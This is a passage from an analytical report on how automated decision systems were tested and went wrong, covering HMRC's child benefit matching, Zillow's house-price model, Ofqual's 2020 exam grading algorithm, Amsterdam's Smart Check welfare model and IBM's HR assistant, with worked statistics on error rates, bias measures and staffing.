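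They also changed the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), because the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify people who remained eligible under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU. The new form had 73 questions on 14 pages, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC sent it out without testing it, and believes most claimants in the rollout received it.

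The third change was unplanned. The Home Office searched the previous 12 months for absences in the pilot, but the previous five years in the rollout. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. It told the National Audit Office that nothing had seemed wrong because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. A stable match rate is weak evidence that the inputs are unchanged. Sorting the matches by departure date would have shown the difference immediately.

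Searching a longer period also makes each match less informative, because an absence four years ago is weak evidence of where a family lives now. Some of the absences had ended before the child in the claim was born.

HMRC could have used the pilot's results to estimate the effect of moving the employment check. Without the check, it would have suspended the 527 people with UK jobs as well. The number of eligible people suspended would have risen from 1,411 to 1,938, and their share of all suspensions from 39% to 46%. At that rate, a rollout of 23,794 cases would produce about 11,000 wrong suspensions, 3,000 of which the check would have prevented. Marks told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026) that staff had instead judged that the move would have no material effect. HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk, and that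 no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

The cross-government board that reviews such data sharing also had a chance to ask about the changes. In June 2025, a month after the workshop, HMRC proposed to the board that the pilot become permanent. HMRC did not mention the changes, which it regarded as internal matters outside the board's remit. The board recommended approval based on results from a process that HMRC had already decided to change. The board has since told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear of major changes between a pilot and a rollout, and it now asks every year.

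### The 2025 rollout

HMRC began in August with 200 to 400 new enquiries a week. It opened 1,438 in the week of 15 September and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. The monthly results in Marks's letter begin in October because HMRC started deciding cases then. It had therefore increased the weekly number fivefold before it knew the outcome of any case. By mid-September it had opened almost 2,000 enquiries, enough to show whether the new process worked as well as the pilot, but it did not wait for the results.

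HMRC says it did not automate these decisions, because a member of staff suspended each payment. But in practice the staff were confirming the result of the matching, because they had little other evidence. The remaining checks were for claimants who had died, no longer received the benefit, worked abroad for the Crown or were already under enquiry, and none of these shows whether an ordinary claimant still lives in Britain. The later decision to end a claim involved more judgement if the claimant had sent evidence.

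HMRC learned of the problem in mid-October from claimants' calls, MPs' letters and press reports, about ten weeks after the first suspensions. But it kept opening enquiries until the end of the month, and the week of 20 October was the busiest of the rollout.

It made its other changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It trained the new staff to do a simplified employment check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, gave them four more weeks to respond and backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

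The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the rollout as things stood in April 2026, when 628 rollout cases were still undecided:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched for absences | 12 months | 5 years |
| Employment check | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54% of matches) | 9,010 (38% of matches) |
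| Suspended although eligible | 1,411 (39% of suspensions) | 14,156 (59% of suspensions) |

The missing employment check can't have caused the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people the check cleared, whether before or after the suspension. HMRC attributes the fall to the phone confirmations, and the National Audit Office agrees that these probably made it easier to pass as eligible. The simplified employment check also gave claimants more benefit of the doubt than the original, and the five-year search may have produced worse matches. To separate these explanations, HMRC would have to request documents from a random sample of the people it cleared by phone.

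Moving the check did affect who lost money in the meantime. The 5,327 people it eventually cleared were 38% of the eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended. The other 8,829 would have lost their payments even if the simplified check had come first, so putting it back fixed only part of the problem. A more important change for them is that HMRC now asks for evidence first and suspends the payment only if the claimant does not reply within a month. An eligible family with a false match then only has to do some paperwork, provided they answer in time.

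### Why the first results were misleading

For months, nobody outside HMRC could tell whether the scheme was catching mostly emigrants or mostly residents. The figures in Marks's letter show that the published share of ineligible claimants rose and fell sharply. The last column is calculated from those figures. Its lower bound applies if every open case turns out to be eligible, and its upper bound applies if every one turns out to be ineligible.

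| End of month | Cases closed | Ineligible, as a share of closed cases | Cases still open | Possible final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% | 20,800 | 3% to 90% |
| November | 11,800 | 8% | 12,000 | 4% to 55% |
| December | 13,800 | 8% | 10,000 | 4% to 46% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% | 5,700 | 21% to 45% |
| February | 23,300 | 41% | 500 | 40% to 42% |
| July (to the 27th) | 23,700 | 39% | 100 | 39% |

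Eligible parents' cases tended to close first, so the early closures were not typical. An eligible parent could settle the matter by phone the same day, and in November HMRC cleared thousands of people through their payroll records. Families that had emigrated had little reason to reply, so HMRC had to wait for its extended deadlines to pass before ending their claims. Of the roughly 9,500 cases it closed in January and February, it found about 8,600 (91%) ineligible.

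Critics and officials could both find support in the autumn figures. The Detail reported that by the end of December only 4.3% of the suspended families had been found to be claiming incorrectly, though it noted that thousands of cases were unresolved. In mid-November, HMRC told the Cabinet Office that it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible, according to an internal report that The Detail obtained. By the end of that month, HMRC had confirmed so many people as eligible that the ineligible share could no longer exceed 55%. Marks gave a more accurate estimate in January, when he told the Treasury Committee to expect between 30% and 50%.

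The figures he gave that day contained a different kind of error. He said 17,048 people had been confirmed as eligible by the end of December, but the corrected figure is 12,800. HMRC had wrongly included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter Marks sent in March. The same review raised the number of Northern Ireland claimants in the rollout from 346 to about 800. Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, had given Parliament the figure of 346 as late as 26 January (*Child Benefit*, 2026).

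Even the final 39% is uncertain as a measure of how many people had left. Marks said in January that HMRC deemed about 5,600 claimants to have left the country because they had not responded to any letter or call. Some may have emigrated, but others may never have seen the letter or given up on the form. The published results do not separate them from people whose emigration HMRC confirmed by other means. Reconsiderations had already helped to reduce the ineligible total from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July. The phone confirmations could have caused the opposite error by letting some ineligible people keep the benefit.

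### Northern Ireland in the pilot results

The matching worked worst in Northern Ireland. Many people there use Dublin airport, and the land border with the Republic of Ireland has no passport checks. Someone who flies out of Belfast and returns through Dublin can drive back into the UK without leaving any record. One mother who had done this after a short family holiday had to provide three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records.

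MPs asked why the pilot had not revealed the problem. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, replied that it had probably included only 140 or so cases from Northern Ireland, which might have been too few. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* gives the pilot's results for a similar number of cases. Home Office data indicated that 129 families in Northern Ireland had left the country, but only 28 had. The other 101, or 78%, were false positives.

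HMRC has not published this breakdown, but the figures are consistent with what it has published. The article's error rate for the whole UK is 43%, close to the 46% calculated from the National Audit Office's table if people cleared by the employment check are counted as false positives. The 78% therefore appears to describe all the matches before that check removed anyone.

Because the pilot used a random sample of claimants, the usual formula gives the uncertainty in that 78%:

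standard error = √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 129) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

The true rate of false positives in Northern Ireland was very probably between 71% and 85%. At the UK's rate of 46%, HMRC would have expected about 59 false positives among the 129 families, give or take six, but it got 101. Detecting a small difference requires a larger sample, but this one was more than large enough to detect a gap of over 30 points. If The Detail's numbers are right, Athow's explanation therefore fails, because HMRC had enough cases, and a table of results by region would have shown the fault before the rollout.

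The rollout confirmed it when HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 (90%) eligible. These 826 claimants were only 3.5% of all the people suspended, so even an error rate that high barely changed the national average. An internal assessment before the rollout had called the risk of wrongly stopping payments "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit*.

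The employment check would have helped here, but not enough. HMRC restored 134 payments when it applied the check to the 346 Northern Ireland cases it then knew of, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. HMRC addressed the cause by leaving out Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. At first it also left out everyone else in Northern Ireland, but it readmitted them in April 2026 because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's.

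HMRC could also have predicted the fault without statistics. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to advise people on tax and benefits, told The Detail that it had not heard about the scheme beforehand and would have warned of the risk to people in Northern Ireland. Someone who knows how people in a region travel can say which group to examine separately, and the pilot results can then show how large the problem is.

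### The savings and the restart

HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. That is more than four years of payments for one child, so the estimate evidently covers much more than the payments HMRC would have made that year. HMRC had originally expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years. The projected return, including some smaller checks, was about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects from work of this kind.

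The return will probably be lower than that. HMRC has not yet added the cost of repairing the scheme, and Marks now expects the savings to fall short of the roughly £350 million in the 2024 budget. Still, if the scheme achieved half the projected savings at the projected cost, it would return £7 for every £1 spent, so the financial case for using travel data is strong. HMRC also argues that troubling fewer than 1% of recipients is better than making every family reconfirm its eligibility periodically. The National Audit Office thinks the experience should not deter HMRC from trying such methods.

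None of this justifies what HMRC did with the employment check. The 5,327 people it cleared were entitled to their money, so suspending their payments saved nothing and added work for a department that handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout.

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the data, put an employment check back at the start and excluded cases where the child was born after the absence. It cut the initial form to at most 18 questions and sent the long form only to people whose answers suggested they might qualify under the withdrawal agreement. In the second half of April it increased the number of new enquiries to 100 a week. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100, so the weekly number must have risen well above 100 by then.

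HMRC has since moved the scheme into normal operation. To support this decision, Marks reports that almost half of the about 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But the closed cases are only 16% of those opened since March. At a similar point in the first rollout, at the end of October 2025, the ineligible share was 19%, less than half the final 39%. The process has changed since then, so the final share could be higher or lower than the new figure, and it is too early to treat that figure as an improvement.

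HMRC and the Home Office are also considering using a longer period to identify people who have left, to make up for some of the lost savings. A safeguard would exclude absences from before the family received the benefit. The results from spring 2026 would not show how well this longer search works, so HMRC would need to try it on a small batch and wait until nearly all of those cases had closed.

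### Student immigration records in the United States

In spring 2025 the US government terminated the immigration records of thousands of foreign students after a computer search for their names. The government uses these records to track whether students are complying with the terms of their visas, and students who lost them feared arrest and deportation. For the search, officials ran about 1.3 million names through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database of police and court information, and got about 6,400 matches. These figures became public in *Patel v. Lyons*, a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington, D.C.

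A correct match in the FBI database may show only that the police once stopped or charged someone. Akshar Patel, who brought the lawsuit, had been charged with reckless driving but not convicted. His name was on a list of 734 students, and emails produced in court showed that an official replied to the list within a day with an instruction to terminate all their records. On 25 April, after judges around the country ordered the government to reinstate individual students, its lawyers announced that it was restoring the records.

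## Testing predictive models against outcomes and human judgement

A child benefit claimant either lives in Britain or does not, so HMRC could eventually check its matches against the facts. Other automated decision systems rely on a prediction, such as the price a house will fetch in a few months or the grade a pupil would have got in an exam. Nobody knows the right answer when the system makes the decision. An organisation can still test the model beforehand by having it predict the known outcomes of past cases.

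The developers first have to set some of those cases aside. They fit the model to the rest, the *training data*, but it can fit these too closely by picking up coincidences that will not recur. Its error rate on the cases set aside is a better guide to how it will perform in use. But if both sets come from the same years, the test cannot show what happens when conditions change. Developers can test this by *back-testing*, in which they might fit the model only to data up to the end of 2018, use it to predict 2019, and compare the predictions with what happened. They should also calculate the results for each group separately, because an average can hide a group that fares badly, as HMRC's national figures hid Northern Ireland's results.

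The last comparison is with a *human baseline*, the error rate of the people who would otherwise decide the same cases. A model with a high error rate can still be worth using if people do worse. Defenders of a flawed model often point out that the valuers, teachers or caseworkers it replaces make mistakes too. This is usually true, but to show that people do worse, someone has to measure their errors and the model's on the same cases, using the same definition of an error.

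### Zillow Offers and its price forecasts

In 2018, the American property website Zillow launched Zillow Offers to buy houses directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them at a profit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot*, Zillow set its offers with its own pricing algorithm, the Zestimate, which estimates a property's likely selling price. Zillow paid the owner before renovating and reselling the house, so a sound offer required predicting both the home's present value and how prices would move before the resale.

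On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. The division that traded homes lost $422 million before tax that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. It could still lose money after announcing the closure because it owned about 9,800 homes and had about 8,200 more under contract, according to RISMedia's *Zillow Flames Out iBuying, Cites Unpredictability* (2021). The business lost $881 million in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that MIT Sloan Management Review cites.

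### How an unbiased price model loses money

A buyer can lose money in this way even if its model is right on average. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000. The model values half 5% too high and half 5% too low, so its typical error is 5% and its average error is zero. The buyer offers each owner the price the model predicts.

Owners know things about their homes that the model does not account for, and they can ask an estate agent. Suppose 50 owners get a high offer and 40 accept it. Another 50 get a low offer, and only the 10 who need a quick sale accept.

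| Model's estimate | Offer | Offers made | Offers accepted | Result per purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too high | $420,000 | 50 | 40 | −$20,000 | −$800,000 |
| 5% too low | $380,000 | 50 | 10 | +$20,000 | +$200,000 |
| All | $400,000 on average | 100 | 50 | −$12,000 on average | −$600,000 |

The company overpays by an average of 3% on the homes it buys, before renovation costs, although a test on all 100 homes would show no bias. Sellers decide which offers become purchases, and they prefer the ones that are too high. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

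Lowering every offer by $12,000 does not solve the problem, because fewer owners then accept. The high offers are now $408,000 and the low ones $368,000. If 30 owners accept high offers and only one accepts a low offer, the company still overpays by about $6,700 per home. It has to calculate its margin from the offers that owners would accept at the new price.

Real errors vary in size. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and owners accept only offers above the true value, the average overpayment is:

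5% × √(2/π) ≈ 4%

On a $400,000 home, that loss is $16,000. Halving the model's typical error would halve the loss, but only a perfect model or a large enough margin would eliminate it.

A shift in the market adds an error that all the homes share. Suppose the model expects prices to rise by 4% between purchase and resale, and they rise by 1%. The company then gets about $12,000 less than it expected for every home, including those it bought cheaply. Buying more homes averages out the errors specific to single houses, but it increases the total shortfall from the shared error.

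### What Zillow's results reveal about its forecasts

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down averages about $31,400 per home bought, or 8% of Zillow's average sale price that quarter, which was roughly $387,000. The figure is rough because Zillow had already resold some of the homes it bought, and the homes it bought and sold may differ in price. Even so, the loss is far too large to be explained by random errors in individual estimates. If each estimate had an independent random error of about 5%, the average error over 9,680 randomly chosen homes would be about 0.05%. The likely causes are adverse selection, a forecasting error that affected many homes at once, or offers that Zillow deliberately set high. Zillow's published results do not distinguish between these causes.

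Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". MIT Sloan Management Review likewise attributes the losses to a model that had some success in earlier years but did not adjust to a more volatile market in 2021. Despite that success, Zillow Group reports that the homes division lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020, though this figure includes the division's running costs and so does not measure how accurate the forecasts were.

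Only the resale price shows whether an estimate was right, but Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold. It was also short of capacity to renovate and resell, which pushed some sales into the fourth quarter and delayed the evidence. In mid-October it paused purchases for the rest of the year, citing these constraints, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. HMRC made a similar mistake when it increased its weekly enquiries before it knew how the first ones had ended. A company that buys homes can guard against this by limiting its purchases until enough of the earlier homes have sold. It can also detect adverse selection by comparing its errors on accepted and refused offers, since many of the refused homes later sell to someone else.

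Back-testing is less useful when a market is unlike any in the data. MIT Sloan Management Review describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, the rating agency Moody's estimated possible mortgage losses under 1,250 economic scenarios. But it based the estimates on past loan performance and extended the loss figures for ordinary mortgages to riskier ones. Because the scenarios all relied on the same assumption, adding more of them did not make the test stricter. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating.

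Human valuers might have done no better than the Zestimate in 2021. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data company Zonda, told Builder that "COVID broke our models" and that it was no surprise they had struggled. But Zillow did not have to buy homes, so its forecasts had to be good enough to make a profit, whether or not they were better than a valuer's. Zillow's older business, which includes advertising for estate agents, made $130 million before tax in the quarter when the homes division lost $422 million.

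### England's exam grades in 2020

The government cancelled England's summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, but pupils still needed grades. A levels, usually taken at 18, mattered most because universities use them to select students. The government told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades similar to that in earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject.

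It decided against simply using the teachers' grades. In the earlier research that Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reviews, about half of such estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. Teachers were better at ranking pupils, with a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 between estimates and results in recent studies, where 1 would be perfect. The model therefore used the rankings:

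1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted this set of grades if the current pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

The model gave weight to the grades teachers had proposed only if a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, taking into account both the current group and earlier years. It used teachers' grades in these cases because no statistical model can predict reliably for so few people.

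In an example from Ofqual's report, a school had 89 candidates over three years, of whom six got an A* (the top grade) and four got a U (a fail). If the school has 30 candidates in 2020 with GCSE results similar to their predecessors', the model gives them about two A*s and one U. The pupil ranked third cannot get an A*, however able, and the pupil ranked last fails even if the teacher expected a D. A pupil's own GCSE results make almost no difference, because the model only uses them combined with the rest of the group's.

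### The back-test on 2019 results

Ofqual tested 11 versions of its approach by using data from earlier years to predict the 2019 grades. The version it chose was less accurate than a modified form of the same model in all eight subjects compared, by up to 1.7 percentage points. Ofqual preferred the chosen version because it gave more even results across schools with different kinds of pupils.

In A-level history, the chosen model predicted exactly the right grade for 68% of candidates. The figure was 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. Weighted by the number of candidates, the average over all 55 subjects comes to about 61%, so about 39% of the predicted A-level grades were wrong.

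Ofqual put more emphasis on predictions within one grade of the right one, though one grade can decide whether a university accepts an applicant. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) reports that, by this measure, the model was accurate for more than 90% of candidates in 51 of the 55 subjects. This count leaves out schools with fewer than ten candidates in a subject. With those schools included, the full report's data show only 41 subjects above 90%. Ofqual had a reason to exclude them, since it planned to rely more on teachers' grades for small groups, but it had no test of those grades.

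A more serious weakness of the test was that Ofqual ranked the 2019 pupils by their actual exam marks, because no teacher rankings existed for that year. This gave the model part of the answer it was supposed to predict, whereas in 2020 it would have to use rankings from teachers, who sometimes got the order wrong. Ofqual described tied marks as the only limitation of this substitute. It could have estimated the effect of ranking errors by scrambling the 2019 rankings until they were about as accurate as teachers' usually are, and then repeating the test.

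A school's overall results can be right while many of its pupils have the wrong grade. If one pupil who deserved an A gets a B, and another who deserved a B gets an A, the school's totals are still correct. The model was built to reproduce those totals. Ofqual argued that the model's errors were unbiased, which would make school and national averages more reliable but would not correct any individual pupil's grade.

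Ofqual also compared the model with exam markers. In a normal year, a marker's judgement does not always lead to the same grade as the senior examiner's, and the model's accuracy fell in a similar range. This comparison is too favourable to the model because the test gave it perfect rankings. The model could also fail a pupil because someone at the same school had failed two years earlier, whereas a marker's error comes from misjudging something the pupil wrote, and the pupil can ask for a second look.

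### Lowered grades and the return to teachers' grades

When Ofqual applied the model to 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% (about 281,000) came out lower than the teacher's grade and 2.2% came out higher. About 25,000 were lowered by two grades or more. The back-test had a similar error rate to this 39%, but only by coincidence, because it measured how often the model predicted exam results wrongly rather than how often it disagreed with teachers.

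| A-level grades in England | Exams, 2019 | Model, 2020 | Teachers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A or higher | about 25% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B or higher | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |

Ofqual had checked the model for bias in three A-level subjects and concluded that it would not widen existing gaps between groups of pupils. But the check left out the exception for small classes, which let teachers' generous grades stand. In Latin, the share of A*s was 19 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.2 points in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points over 2019 in fee-charging independent schools, and by 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. Smaller classes in independent schools probably explain much of this difference. A subgroup test has to cover the whole procedure, including its exceptions, because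 the whole procedure determines pupils' grades.

The evidence that the model penalised poorer pupils is mixed. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the model changed teachers' grades by similar amounts across socio-economic groups. The reductions were larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. However, a pupil in a large college class had less chance of keeping a generous grade from a teacher than one in a small private-school class.

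Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* says the model "did not command public confidence", and the policy changed within the month. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. This reversed every reduction the model had made and kept every increase, so overall results were at least as high as those in the teachers' column of the table. The share of grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to at least 37.7%.

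The objection that people also make mistakes is strong here. If past research is a guide, only about half of the teachers' grades were what the pupil would have got in an exam, while the model's accuracy was 61% in a test that favoured it. Giving pupils the higher of two uncertain grades also makes errors in their favour more likely. But nobody tested the two methods on the same pupils under realistic conditions, and because there were no exams in 2020, nobody could compare them afterwards. Ofqual had shown convincingly that teachers' grades would inflate the results, but not that its model would give more pupils the right grade.

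### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was in a better position because its investigators could check individual predictions before they affected anyone. A caseworker reviews each welfare application and can refer it to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant and make home visits. The city finds no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

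In 2019 the city began to design a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. According to a projection in one document, the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

Smart Check gave each application a score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged it if the score was above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems this caused. Staff had partly used subjective judgement to decide which cases counted as "investigation-worthy", so the model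 could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases also had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

An invented example shows why the second problem matters. Suppose a model flags 70% of faulty applications and 30% of sound ones. In 100 training cases, half of them faulty, it flags 35 correctly and 15 wrongly, so 30% of its flags are wrong. In 100 new applications, seven of them faulty, it flags about five correctly and 28 wrongly, so 85% of its flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises, even though the model is the same, because sound applications are far more common in the new group.

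### Four measures of a biased model

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The test could not detect mistakes that both Smart Check and the caseworkers had missed, because the city counted an unflagged application as correct if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it.

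The model turned out to be biased, though how biased depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
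| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a flag against them was more often a mistake. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data counted as worth investigating. When groups differ in this way, no model that wrongly flags anyone can make all four measures equal across the groups. The second measure is the third multiplied by the group's share of sound applications, so those two cannot both be equal.

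The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be false positives than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be false positives.

Unusually, Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way. They were biased in the opposite direction, with more false positives among women and Dutch nationals. The city could now tell that Smart Check would replace one bias with another, and that overall the model's bias would be worse for vulnerable groups.

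To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the sound cases. The retrained model linked foreign nationality less strongly to faulty applications, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the earlier applications. But the gap grew for full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged.

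### The live pilot and the decision to stop

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed again, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city carried out more investigations than before, but the share that found a problem barely changed.

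Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since three months of applications included a limited number of applicants from each group. The city may also have fitted its correction too closely to the applications in which it had found the original bias. A corrected model needs a new test on cases that were not used to design the correction.

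The evidence is limited because data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records. Instead, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign of altered figures, and their findings largely matched the city's internal reports.

During the pilot, Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human baseline to compare it with. The city could have randomly assigned applications to the model or to caseworkers and compared the outcomes over the same three months. Checking a random sample of the applications each left unflagged would have shown what each had missed.

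The result of the Smart Check pilot was clear enough for a decision even without that comparison. The City of Amsterdam had promised in the Dutch register of government algorithms to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Smart Check was still biased and no more effective than the caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, and in late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project. The caseworkers' bias was a good reason to look for an alternative, but Smart Check had to be better than they were to justify the change.

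Some people had opposed the experiment from the start. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Testing for bias cannot resolve that objection, because even an unbiased model would score everyone.

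Stopping after three months kept the harm small, but the city still investigated additional people, some of whom had done nothing wrong. It could have avoided this by first running the corrected model on new applications without acting on the scores, as it had done with the original.

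## Estimating how many cases need a person

Amsterdam hoped that Smart Check would reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose during the pilot. Companies that automate to save labour can similarly misjudge their staffing. To keep enough people to handle the exceptions, they need to know how many exceptions there will be and how long each one takes.

### Running the software beside the old process

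The best time to find out is before any job cuts, while there are still enough staff to handle every case:

1. For a few months, staff settle all cases as before. The software processes the same cases, but its results have no effect.
2. The organisation counts the cases that the software could not settle. It adds those that the software settled wrongly, because a person will have to correct them.
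3. Staff record how long they spend on each of these cases and on the ones that the software got right.
4. The organisation multiplies the number of exceptions by the average time they take, for its busiest weeks as well as for normal ones.

An organisation can test a chatbot by giving it a random share of the enquiries and leaving the phone line open to everyone. The chatbot cannot run silently in the background, because what people write next depends on its replies. The organisation should also count people who phone about something the chatbot seemed to have settled. Suppose the chatbot handles 1,000 enquiries and passes 60 to staff, which looks like an exception rate of 6%. If another 30 people phone within two weeks because its answer did not help, the rate is 9%, and staff have 90 cases to handle instead of 60.

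Small trials give only a rough estimate. For 60 exceptions in 1,000 randomly chosen enquiries, the uncertainty is:

standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. The share of cases automated hardly changes over that range, from 95.5% to 92.5%, but the number of cases for staff could be up to a quarter higher or lower than the estimate. Narrowing the range to half a percentage point either way would take a sample of about 9,000 enquiries.

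### Why automating 94% of requests saves less than 94% of the work

The cases left for people tend to be the slow ones. Suppose software settles 94 of every 100 requests, each of which used to take a person one unit of time, and the other six take five units each. Before automation, staff did 94 + 30 = 124 units of work. They still have to do 30 of them:

30 ÷ 124 ≈ 24%

The software has saved 76% of the work. A manager who expected it to save 94% and cut the staff by that much would have enough people for about 7.4 units of work, a quarter of what is needed.

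For an exception rate *e* and exceptions that take *k* times as long as other cases, the share of the work left is:

*ek* ÷ (1 − *e* + *ek*)

| Exception rate | Work left if exceptions take the same time | If they take 5 times as long | If they take 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| 6% | 6% | 24% | 39% |
| 9% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 56% | 71% |

Exceptions need to be timed separately because the old average handling time can understate the work they take. In the example, the average was 1.24 units per request, so a manager who budgeted that much for each of the six exceptions would plan for 7.4 units of work, when they actually take 30.

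The formula also assumes that the number of requests stays the same. If requests rise by 20%, the work left for staff also rises by 20%, unless all the additional requests are easy.

### IBM's human-resources assistant

The 94% and 6% figures are best known from press reports about AskHR, IBM's assistant for employees' questions about matters such as pay and holidays. Quartz reports that AskHR handled roughly 94% of requests and that the other 6% showed the limits of full automation. According to Quartz, IBM then announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. HRKatha (2025) adds that IBM had laid off nearly 8,000 people in 2023, most of them in human resources (HR).

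In IBM's own account, *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, the 94% is a "containment rate of common questions", so it excludes unusual requests. If common questions made up 80% of all requests, AskHR would settle about 75% of the total and leave 25% to people. If those took five times as long as the rest, they would account for 62% of the work. Containment also usually means only that a conversation ended without a transfer to a person, so it includes employees who gave up.

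The number of HR jobs lost was also much smaller than 8,000. According to SHRM, an association of HR professionals, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company had replaced hundreds of HR employees with AI agents and that its total employment had gone up. Computing's *IBM cuts 8,000 jobs amid AI expansion* repeats the 8,000 figure for the whole company but puts the number of HR positions replaced by AI agents at around 200.

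IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* presents the hiring as a way to avoid a shortage of experienced staff in three to five years. The new jobs are in all business units, including software and marketing. *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026) reports that HR employees will spend more of their time stepping in when chatbots fall short, but none of IBM's accounts mentions rehiring HR staff because of the 6%.

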